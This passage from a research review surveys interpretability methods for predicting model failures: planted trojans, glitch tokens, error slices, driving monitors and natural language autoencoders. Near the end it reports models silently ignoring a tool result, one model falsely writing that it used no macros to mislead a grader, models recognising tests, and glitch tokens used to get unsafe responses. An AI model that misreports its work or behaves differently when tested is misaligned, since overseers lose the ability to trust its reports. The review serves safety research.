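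*More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* (Gordon, 2021) describes RoCUS, a version of the method for robots. RoCUS showed that a navigation robot tended to pass close to obstacles because of how researchers had collected its training data. This would be dangerous if the robot's sensors were inaccurate, but a test of task completion could easily have missed it because the robot was completing its task.

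The main difficulty is getting a distribution to sample from. Booth and colleagues could write one down for simple scenes, but for digits and clothes they had to train a second network to generate images. The method also works only when a few underlying variables describe the input, which rules out most photographs. They warn that people may trust a model too much if the search finds nothing wrong.

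### Predicting a mistake from a picture of a feature

The methods so far start from the output, but we can also start from a feature inside the network and look for inputs that activate it. Feature visualisation begins with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen activation, using the same kind of gradient step as counterfactual search. The resulting image shows what the feature responds to, which sometimes includes things unrelated to its apparent function.

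Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of such images for a network that classifies photographs. They collected activations from about a million photographs, placed similar ones near each other, averaged them within each square of a grid and synthesised an image for each average. They could see which squares counted towards which class. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the images that counted towards the shark looked partly like the stitching on a baseball, perhaps because red stitches on white leather resemble gums and teeth. This gave them the idea of pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, which the network then classified as a great white shark.

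*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units in CLIP, a general-purpose model, that respond to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. This suggested that CLIP might treat an object's written name as the object itself. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. They also found a unit that responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and when they put dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified the picture as a piggy bank.

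The third case is a language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the width of earlier lines and works out whether the next word will fit. The count depends on certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that look back to the previous line break. The researchers checked what else these heads responded to and found that they sometimes looked back to "@@", which marks sections in a list of code changes. They predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it, the model became much less likely to break the line in the right place.

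The researchers called this a visual illusion, by analogy with pictures that trick human eyes. They also inserted 180 pairs of characters to check that the effect was specific. Most were only moderately disruptive, and several of the most disruptive were other symbols common in code. A misplaced line break does no damage, but this is a good example of the approach proposed in 2021. The researchers understood a mechanism, derived an input that should break it, and confirmed that it did.

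In all three cases, a person had to look at the explanation and come up with the prediction. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated that step for images with a method called SNAFUE. The method synthesises ten patches that push a classifier towards a chosen wrong class. From 265,457 patches of real photographs, it then picks the 300 that cause the most similar activations and tests those. Researchers had previously reported nine cases of fooling this kind of classifier by pasting one photograph into another, including three from the activation atlas. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. It also found new cases, such as a photocopier that the classifier labelled a printer when a cat was added to the picture, and a tandem bicycle that it labelled a tricycle when a young child was added.

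These failures were much easier to find between similar classes. The researchers tried ten real patches for each of 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, and 6.9% of the patches worked on at least half of the pictures. They then tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian's coat for a street sign would be dangerous. Only one of 1,000 patches worked that often.

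### Looking for flaws that researchers planted

Like Adebayo and colleagues, Casper and colleagues tested tools on planted flaws. They trained an image classifier to make 12 mistakes, called trojans. Four had a small pasted patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four had a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture. The other four had an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the classifier answer "cicada". The patches and styles caused the planted mistake 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects did so 31% to 43% of the time.

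The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools on pictures that contained the pasted patches, and measured how closely each tool's heat map matched the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently did better than a simple program that highlights edges. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the model's output changes.

They then tested nine synthesis tools, including two they had developed. Without any pictures containing the triggers, the tools had to construct images that would lead to the wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people picked the right trigger 49% of the time, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. None of the tools worked in general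 for the visual styles.

Looking deeper inside a network does not always help more. In the 2023 study, images of the internal features most closely linked to the wrong class helped people less than images built directly from the output for that class. The study suggests that this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through many features together, and because images of single features also show a lot that has nothing to do with the trigger.

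The 2023 study concludes that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools, since they didn't need pictures of the trigger. That seems fair as a description of the inputs, but the experiment scored the two kinds of tool differently. It scored heat maps by their overlap with a patch, and synthesised images by how well people could guess the trigger from them. Both results may also be too optimistic, because networks tend to learn planted flaws very strongly, which makes them easier to find than natural ones. People also chose from a list that included the right answer, which a tester looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have.

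The 2024 competition removed the list for four additional flaws, whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Five teams submitted guesses:

| Entry | Secret triggers identified, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | 1 |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | 3 |
| FEUD (Moore and others) | 3 |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and others) | 4 |

This is a large improvement, and Yun's team also set a new record on the original 12 flaws. But both teams that found all four secret triggers compared the flawed network with a clean one, which a tester usually doesn't have. TextCAVs, for example, ranks written concepts by how much they affect a class and picks out those that matter to the flawed network but not to the clean one. Together, the methods had now recovered every patch and every object, but the styles remained very hard to find.

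### Words that a language model never learned

Sometimes a model's weights alone are enough to predict a failure. A separate program, called the tokenizer, splits a language model's input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model, so the vocabulary can include tokens that rarely appear in the training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is in the vocabulary because it was a Reddit username. Such tokens, often called glitch tokens, can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

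*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how to find tokens that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore shrinks towards zero, or stays at its small starting value if there is no decay. Sorting the embeddings from smallest to largest puts the likely untrained tokens first, without running the model. This doesn't work for models that use the same embeddings for input and output, so for those Land and Bartolo measured how closely each embedding's direction matches that of tokens known to be unused.

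They then tested the top 2% of suspects with prompts that should make a model repeat a token, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They found such tokens in all 24 models in their main comparison. These are some of the counts:

| Model | Vocabulary | Suspects tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
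| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The differences fit the explanation. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same data, and the model has very few bad tokens. GPT-J reused the tokenizer from GPT-2, an older model, and has 20 times as many.

Land and Bartolo also used the method to predict which tokens would cause problems in models whose weights are secret. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and some open models use them too, so they tried the open models' bad tokens on OpenAI's models. All of the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some tokens from Anthropic's published tokenizer for Claude 2 caused problems in Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer.

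Inspecting embeddings also located failures in GPT-5. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examined the embeddings of GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model with a vocabulary similar to GPT-5's. About 936 tokens had very small embeddings, but these were reserved tokens and odd bytes. The tokens that caused failures had unusually large embeddings, so the rule about small embeddings would have missed them. Many were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 failed to translate a number of them, while Claude 4 answered correctly every time. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it gave a word in Malayalam. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a related pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where groups of tokens that were probably too common in the training data left a strong trace in the output weights.

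The problem persists in newer models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open models. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens (6.8%), and the figure rises to 11.9% when failures to spell a token or count its characters are included. These rates are much higher than most of Land and Bartolo's, but that doesn't mean models have got worse, because *GlitchPatch* treated a single wrong answer as a failure.

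Tang and colleagues also provide good evidence that the tokens themselves cause the errors. Their repair changes only how the text is split, so that the model receives several familiar tokens in place of the bad one. This fixed 85% of the bad tokens on average. One of them was "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which a model had described as a game about building forts.

They cite a forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, as evidence that Claude Opus 5 also has glitch tokens, but the post is about an ordinary phrase, "see the below", followed by a dash. Its author suspects that the model treats this as an unfinished prompt and starts completing it. Inspecting embeddings would not have found the phrase, because every word in it is common.

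### Realistic inputs and the black-box alternative

A constructed input can count as an edge case only if people would expect a particular output. If a search produces coloured static and the classifier labels it "bullfrog", that isn't an error, because the image has no right answer. An image of a whale with a baseball stuck to it does have a right answer, but it is a very unlikely photograph, so it is more useful as a clue to more realistic failures. A tester might then try a red and white buoy next to a whale, where a failure would be much more serious. Casper and colleagues accept that synthesised features are not real inputs, but point out that this also lets the search go beyond the data developers already have.

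Other constructed inputs can occur in ordinary use. Fruit often has writing on it, and bad tokens can turn up in product names, databases and code. An attacker can also make a rare input common. When Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them before the repair and 6.1% after it.

Whether explanations find these inputs more efficiently than black-box testing is a separate question. Bayes-TrEx is itself a black-box test when it searches simple scenes. "Bayes-TrEx" contrasts its method with fuzzing, in which a program tries many altered inputs to trigger rare faults such as numerical errors. That contrast is about which inputs each method looks for, not its access to the model's internals.

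The best direct comparison comes from under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo tested 49,575 tokens of an open model called OLMo and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 tokens whose embeddings looked most suspicious found 175 of these, or 92%. A random sample of the same size would contain about four, so the embeddings made the search more than 40 times as efficient. But testing the full vocabulary is also feasible. Tang and colleagues did so with their own test on vocabularies of up to 262,144 tokens. *GlitchMiner* (2024) falls between these two approaches, using gradients to choose which tokens to try next and looking for those that leave the model most uncertain about its output.

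The potential savings are larger for images, because nobody can try every one. Testing all 265,457 of SNAFUE's real patches on 50 pictures would take about 13 million trials for each pair of classes. SNAFUE needs 15,000, plus about 20,000 to build the synthetic patches. The SNAFUE study didn't include the exhaustive test, so it isn't known how many working patches the shortlist misses. The planted-flaw benchmark didn't include a black-box search either, so it can't show whether the best tool's 49% is better than a tester could do by pasting in common objects and watching the output.

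## Describing groups of failures and warning of them in use

A description of a group of failures is more useful than a single example, such as a whale with a baseball stuck to it, because it can help a developer predict which ordinary photographs the classifier will get wrong, including ones nobody has tried. Researchers call such a group an error slice, and they call the search for these groups slice discovery. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a detector for self-driving cars that misses stop signs in snow. A company that knew this could collect more pictures of snow or keep its cars out of snowy regions.

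An average error rate can hide a small group of inputs that the model often gets wrong. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 road pictures and gets 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. In 100 of the pictures, a person partly hides a bicycle, and the model gets 30 of these wrong. The error rate is 30% for this group and 1.7% for the other 9,900 pictures, so the group raises the average by only 0.3 percentage points. A tester who looked at 20 randomly chosen errors would see about three from the group, which is probably too few to suggest a pattern.

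### From scattered errors to a named group

Finding the group usually takes four steps. Developers describe each picture by a neural network's activations. They cluster pictures with similar activations, or fit a small decision tree that separates errors from correct answers. A person works out what the pictures in a group have in common. Finally, someone uses new pictures to check that the group's error rate is higher.

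Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, carried out the first three steps with a method called Barlow. They applied it to ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, Barlow works like this:

1. Run the pictures through a network trained to resist adversarial examples, whose features are easier to visualise than those of an ordinary network. Record the activations in the layer just before the output.
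2. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested model gets a picture wrong.
3. Fit a decision tree with at most three levels, which divides the pictures according to whether a feature is above or below some value.
4. Show a person the pictures in which the feature is strongest, along with heat maps and versions that exaggerate the feature, so that they can name it.

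To decide which groups matter most, Barlow multiplies two quantities:

error rate = errors in the group / pictures in the group

error coverage = errors in the group / all errors

The bicycle group would score 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045, and the rest of the pictures 0.017 × 0.85 = 0.015. A group of two pictures, both wrong, would score only 0.01 despite its error rate of 100%.

The tested model, a standard image classifier called ResNet-50, misclassified 31% of purses overall, but 42% of those for which a feature that responds to buckles was weak. Its error rate for monasteries without greenery was about 25 percentage points higher than its average for monasteries. These findings could help an engineer, but the groups can be large. The published rates imply that nearly half of the purses lack a clear buckle, which makes this a common weakness rather than an edge case.

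Singla and colleagues measured these error rates on the same pictures they had used to train the model and fit the trees, because ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class and only 50 for validation. An increase of 11 percentage points across some 600 purses is too large to be luck, but the rate on new purses could be quite different. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) includes separate validation data in its definition of the task, because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to group.

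Barlow also doesn't show which features the tested model uses, because it takes its features from the other, more robust network. The split on buckles shows that errors are more common without a buckle, but not that the tested model looks for one. Singla and colleagues intend their rules to guide engineers, not to predict failures. When they tried Barlow with 14 practitioners at Microsoft, every practitioner could describe at least one of the two sets of features shown to them, and ten could describe both. One noticed that a feature linked to errors on seat belts looked like "a hair detector".

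Hazem Fahmy and colleagues used explanations of the tested network itself. They clustered LRP heat maps to identify inputs that cause failures, much as SpRAy does to find shortcuts, according to *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022). They then used those inputs to retrain a network that detects where a driver is looking. In later work, they passed the inputs to a program that searches for further test cases.

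### Groups that look worse by chance

Checking on new data matters most when a program has searched through many groups. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool called Slice Finder that searches tables of data for groups such as "education = doctorate". Their example is a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each group S, Slice Finder compares the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) with its average loss on everyone else, S′:

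t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S/|S| + σ²_S′/|S′|)

Here μ is the average loss, σ² is its variance and |S| is the number of people in the group. In a single test, a large t is unlikely to arise by chance. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁸).

Newer searches consider far more than eight groups. HiBug2, a method that combines descriptive tags such as an object's type and whether something hides it, produced 3,666 groups on one benchmark. If none were really worse than average, tests at the 5% level would still flag about 183. Even an error rate of 30% can be due to chance in a small group. If a model's error rate is 2% everywhere, a group of ten pictures has less than a 0.1% chance of containing three or more errors, but about three out of 3,666 such groups would contain that many.

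Slice Finder limits false alarms by giving the search a budget for them. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds some back. It also ignores groups where the difference in loss is too small to matter, even if it is statistically significant.

These safeguards make edge cases harder to find. For the same gap in loss, making a group four times as large about doubles its t, so larger groups pass more easily. *FreaAI* (2021) describes the same tendency in its own significance test and treats it as an advantage, since larger groups are more useful to developers. But edge cases are often rare, and a situation that appears in only five pictures will probably never pass such a test. If the group has a name, a tester can get round this by collecting more pictures that match it.

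Johnson and colleagues tested whether people describe groups of failures correctly. They showed 15 participants 40 groups from two slice-discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe the kind of picture on which an object detector did badly. The researchers then found up to 40 new pictures that matched each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Participants were more likely to describe these groups correctly than random collections of errors.

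However, whether a participant's description was right had no significant association with how many pictures in the group matched it. For example, a group might contain 20 missed stop signs, all in snow, even though the detector finds hundreds of other stop signs in snow. Participants also often described the same group differently. Earlier researchers had commonly judged these algorithms by whether the pictures in a group shared an obvious feature, which now looks like a poor test.

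### Starting with the description

Writing the descriptions first and then testing them can avoid the need to name a cluster that is hard to interpret. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that find objects in pictures. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on captions of the actual data. A second model, which can process images, scores how well each object fits each description, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises.

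The method kept the description "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected very distant cars, because the errors on them showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars severely hidden by trees to decide either way. The method is better than a list of suspicions because it can reject a description that sounds plausible.

To evaluate the method, three researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 images and defined 42 patterns of failure, half of them for object detection. On the detection patterns, GH-ESD and HiBug2 compared as follows:

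| Method | Groups proposed | Share that matched a known pattern | Share of known patterns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

GH-ESD's much shorter list is easier for a developer to act on. The scores may be too high, though, because the same language model wrote GH-ESD's descriptions and judged the matches. The test also covered only patterns the researchers already knew about, since they replaced all other errors with correct answers. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions are useful. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people, and its score for finding bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle pictures.

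GH-ESD doesn't use the detector's internal workings. On average, 73% of its ten best matches for each known pattern were correct. The figure was 62% when it used only the language model's general knowledge of what makes pictures difficult, and 21% when it used only descriptions drawn from the data. In this case, most of the accuracy came from good guesses combined with access to the detector's errors, which counts against the idea that finding such groups requires explaining the detector. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that are rare in the data.

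Testers of image generators can avoid the shortage of data by writing as many prompts as they like. *FailureAtlas* (2025) combined objects and attributes into prompts and reported 247,430 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 in the newer SDXL Turbo, more than any developer could read. The totals are also a poor guide to which model is better. SDXL Turbo was more robust but had more error slices, partly because the search stops exploring a branch once the model fails, so the weaker model received fewer tests.

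### Warnings while a system is running

A car may also meet a situation that nobody has described. A runtime monitor checks each input as it arrives and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. An early example, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), trained a second network to predict steering errors from heat maps, and its predictions were better than those of a network that used the camera images. ThirdEye, the monitor that Stocco and colleagues built, needs no examples of failure. It assumes that unusual heat maps are a sign of unusual conditions, and works in five steps:

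1. For each camera image, calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. Average this over 20 noisy copies of the image to get a smooth heat map.
2. Reduce the map to one number. The options are its average brightness, how much it has changed since the previous image, and how badly a network trained on normal heat maps reconstructs it.
3. Take the highest number in each window of about a second.
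4. Collect these numbers during normal driving, fit a probability curve to them and set the threshold so that only 5% of normal windows should exceed it.
5. Warn the driver or the car when a window exceeds the threshold.

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in a driving simulator, on a steering network trained in sunny weather. They ran 51 laps with rain, snow, fog or darkness, and 20 laps in sunshine with deliberately damaged versions of the network. The car left the road 349 times. The version of ThirdEye that tracked changes in the heat map gave a warning in 99% of the windows one to three seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle, a monitor that uses only the camera images, did so in 86%. ThirdEye's precision was 44%, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms during normal driving.

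Even that precision would be hard to match on a real road, where failures are much rarer than in the test. An hour of normal driving contains 3,600 one-second windows, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 180 false warnings an hour, which a driver would soon ignore.

Two members of the same team later compared ThirdEye with monitors based on uncertainty. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained several copies of the steering network from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree on familiar roads, so disagreement about the steering angle is a reason for a warning. The researchers also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. These are the averages on the simulated laps from the ThirdEye study:

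| Monitor | Failures predicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| 5 copies of the network | 94% | 78% |
| 50 copies of the network | 94% | 96% |

ThirdEye did worse here than in the original study, partly because Grewal and colleagues adjusted the windows to each recording's actual frame rate. It still predicted 95% of the failures of damaged networks, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. But using several copies of the network worked better overall, and ThirdEye was about 105 times slower because it calculates a heat map for every image. The copies worked best with a stricter threshold, which should allow about four false alarms an hour.

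The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the uncertainty methods required newly trained steering networks while ThirdEye monitored the original one. Avoiding retraining is ThirdEye's main practical advantage. Still, the results give little reason to base a warning on an explanation when disagreement between copies of the network works better. ThirdEye also discards most of the explanation when it reduces the heat map to one number, so a driver who gets the warning doesn't learn what is wrong.

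### Telling users and learning from them

A description of a group can also serve as a warning to a system's users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a message whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, for example that it was 20% accurate for this type of review. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers in advance so that 95% were right on ordinary items, but only 40% and 20% in two weak groups.

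On reviews and birds, participants who saw the AI's answers and the descriptions did better than people working alone. They did not do better on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. They were not significantly more accurate overall than participants who saw only the AI's answers in any of the tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the descriptions themselves improved overall accuracy, although with about 25 people in each condition it could have missed a modest effect.

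The clearest benefit was on two similar kinds of woodpecker. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage. On reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference in the groups where the AI was weak, even though participants only had to reverse its answers. A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing answers that were 20% likely to be right would have made them right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. The message "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better.

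Users can also help developers write the descriptions. In an earlier study, *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) trained a model that detected with over 99% accuracy whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. The researchers showed some of its errors to paid workers, who wrote 163 short reports on why they thought it had failed. Ten AI practitioners then explored the reports with a tool called Deblinder, which places related words near each other on a map. Seven suspected that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or no rims, and five suspected that it failed on dark or tinted lenses.

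Such reports can describe details that no existing label covers. Reports from people using a finished product can also reveal situations missing from the test data, which slice discovery cannot do. This experiment didn't test that, because the workers saw only errors the researchers had already found. Error reports also leave out cases where the model was right. Many complaints about clear frames might mean only that clear frames are common, so Deblinder lets developers search for new photographs and see how often the model fails on them.

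The suspicions were at least useful for training. Adding 673 photographs based on the most common suspicions improved the model more, at almost every size of training set, than adding 644 general photographs of people with and without glasses. The practitioners expected the approach to suit tasks like pedestrian detection, where anyone can see that the model is wrong, but not financial data, where users would rarely recognise an error.

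## Reading a language model's internal states to find unexpected behaviour

Language models are harder to check than a model that detects glasses in photographs, where anyone can look at the photograph and see whether the model missed a pair. People can type anything into a language model, and most replies have no single right answer. Replies can also go wrong in ways that developers haven't thought to test for, such as being in a language the user doesn't speak, so developers need a way to find out what to test. The model's activations might provide one, but they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

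An older tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and training makes most of the weights a equal to zero. A person or another language model then reads the text where a feature is strongest and labels the feature, for example "chocolate in recipes". Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on this technique. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that researchers didn't expect, but simpler tools beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to find. Sparse autoencoders are also limited to the features in their dictionary, and someone still has to work out what a set of active features means.

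### Turning an activation into text and back

A newer tool explains activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers have no correct descriptions to compare the paragraphs against, so they judge them by how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation.

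Training works like this:

1. Cut ordinary text off at random points. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at each cut.
2. Train the verbaliser to write that summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Without this head start, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
3. Collect new activations from one layer, in the middle or later part of the model, and have the verbaliser describe them.
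4. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original activation.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce that distance. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small distances, with a penalty that helps to keep the text readable.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

If z is the description and AR(z) is the activation rebuilt from it, the reconstruction loss is

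L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The real systems scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, so the text leaves out at least a fifth of the variation. The score doesn't directly measure whether the text's statements are true, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of them are correct.

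In principle, the two models could develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took a description of the activation at the end of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, after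 which the model gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar test on a rhyming couplet, editing the description changed the planned rhyme about half the time. The number experiment is fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### English prompts, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that the word "vodka" was not the cause, though someone reading only the prompt would probably blame it. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached that word, along with the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the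 model still answered in Russian.

They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often each language came up in the descriptions. The language of the eventual reply appeared consistently, long before the model started writing it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the verbaliser was just prone to mentioning foreign languages.

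The early and persistent references led the researchers to guess that some training examples had started out in a foreign language, and that someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

The champagne test only shows that the word "vodka" wasn't necessary. The faulty data is much better evidence, because the researchers predicted something specific about the files before looking at them. An even stronger test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops. People had already seen the odd replies, so the descriptions helped to explain the failure but didn't discover it. The explanation can still help with edge cases, since it implies that the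 model may switch to any language in the faulty examples, including languages not yet seen in a reply.

Automated testing also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools, and the researchers again read its internal states to find out why. In one example, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its internal states indicated that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer over the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote the number, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They then used a separate method, attribution graphs, to trace the influence of individual features, and found that an "ends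 in 91" feature from the earlier calculation had outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

A third case looks more like concealment. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line to the script saying it had used none. Its written output didn't explain the line, but the descriptions of its internal states referred to misleading whoever graded the task.

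Descriptions of a model's internal states can also cast doubt on other safety tests. A test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model treats the two situations alike. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 replies and had a grader check the descriptions for signs that the model represented the situation as a test. The grader found such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

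Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the rate of flagged replies changed as expected. The rate rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. The percentages are less informative than these changes, because a reply counts if any one of its 50 descriptions shows a sign. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions flagged fewer replies than the model's written reasoning did.

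### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about the annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty, a description might name a king or a historical source that the passage never mentions. Another description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't include it.

The training method may help to explain this. A false statement about a Joseon king can still improve the score because it helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted statements one at a time, the reconstruction suffered most from losing true statements, less from losing false ones on the right subject, and least from losing irrelevant ones. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training.

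The researchers therefore read the descriptions for general themes. Claims about a text's subject were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The Russian case meets both standards. The researchers could establish these rules of thumb only for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. It is harder to know whether the rules also hold for claims about the model's own processing, such as an intention to mislead a grader, so Anthropic tries to confirm a finding by an independent method before fully trusting it.

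The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The investigator has to choose which tokens to examine, which requires some suspicion of where the unexpected behaviour might be. Anthropic also has a tool that needs less computation, the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts with one fixed linear calculation per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from an improved version that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

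### Auditing models with hidden flaws

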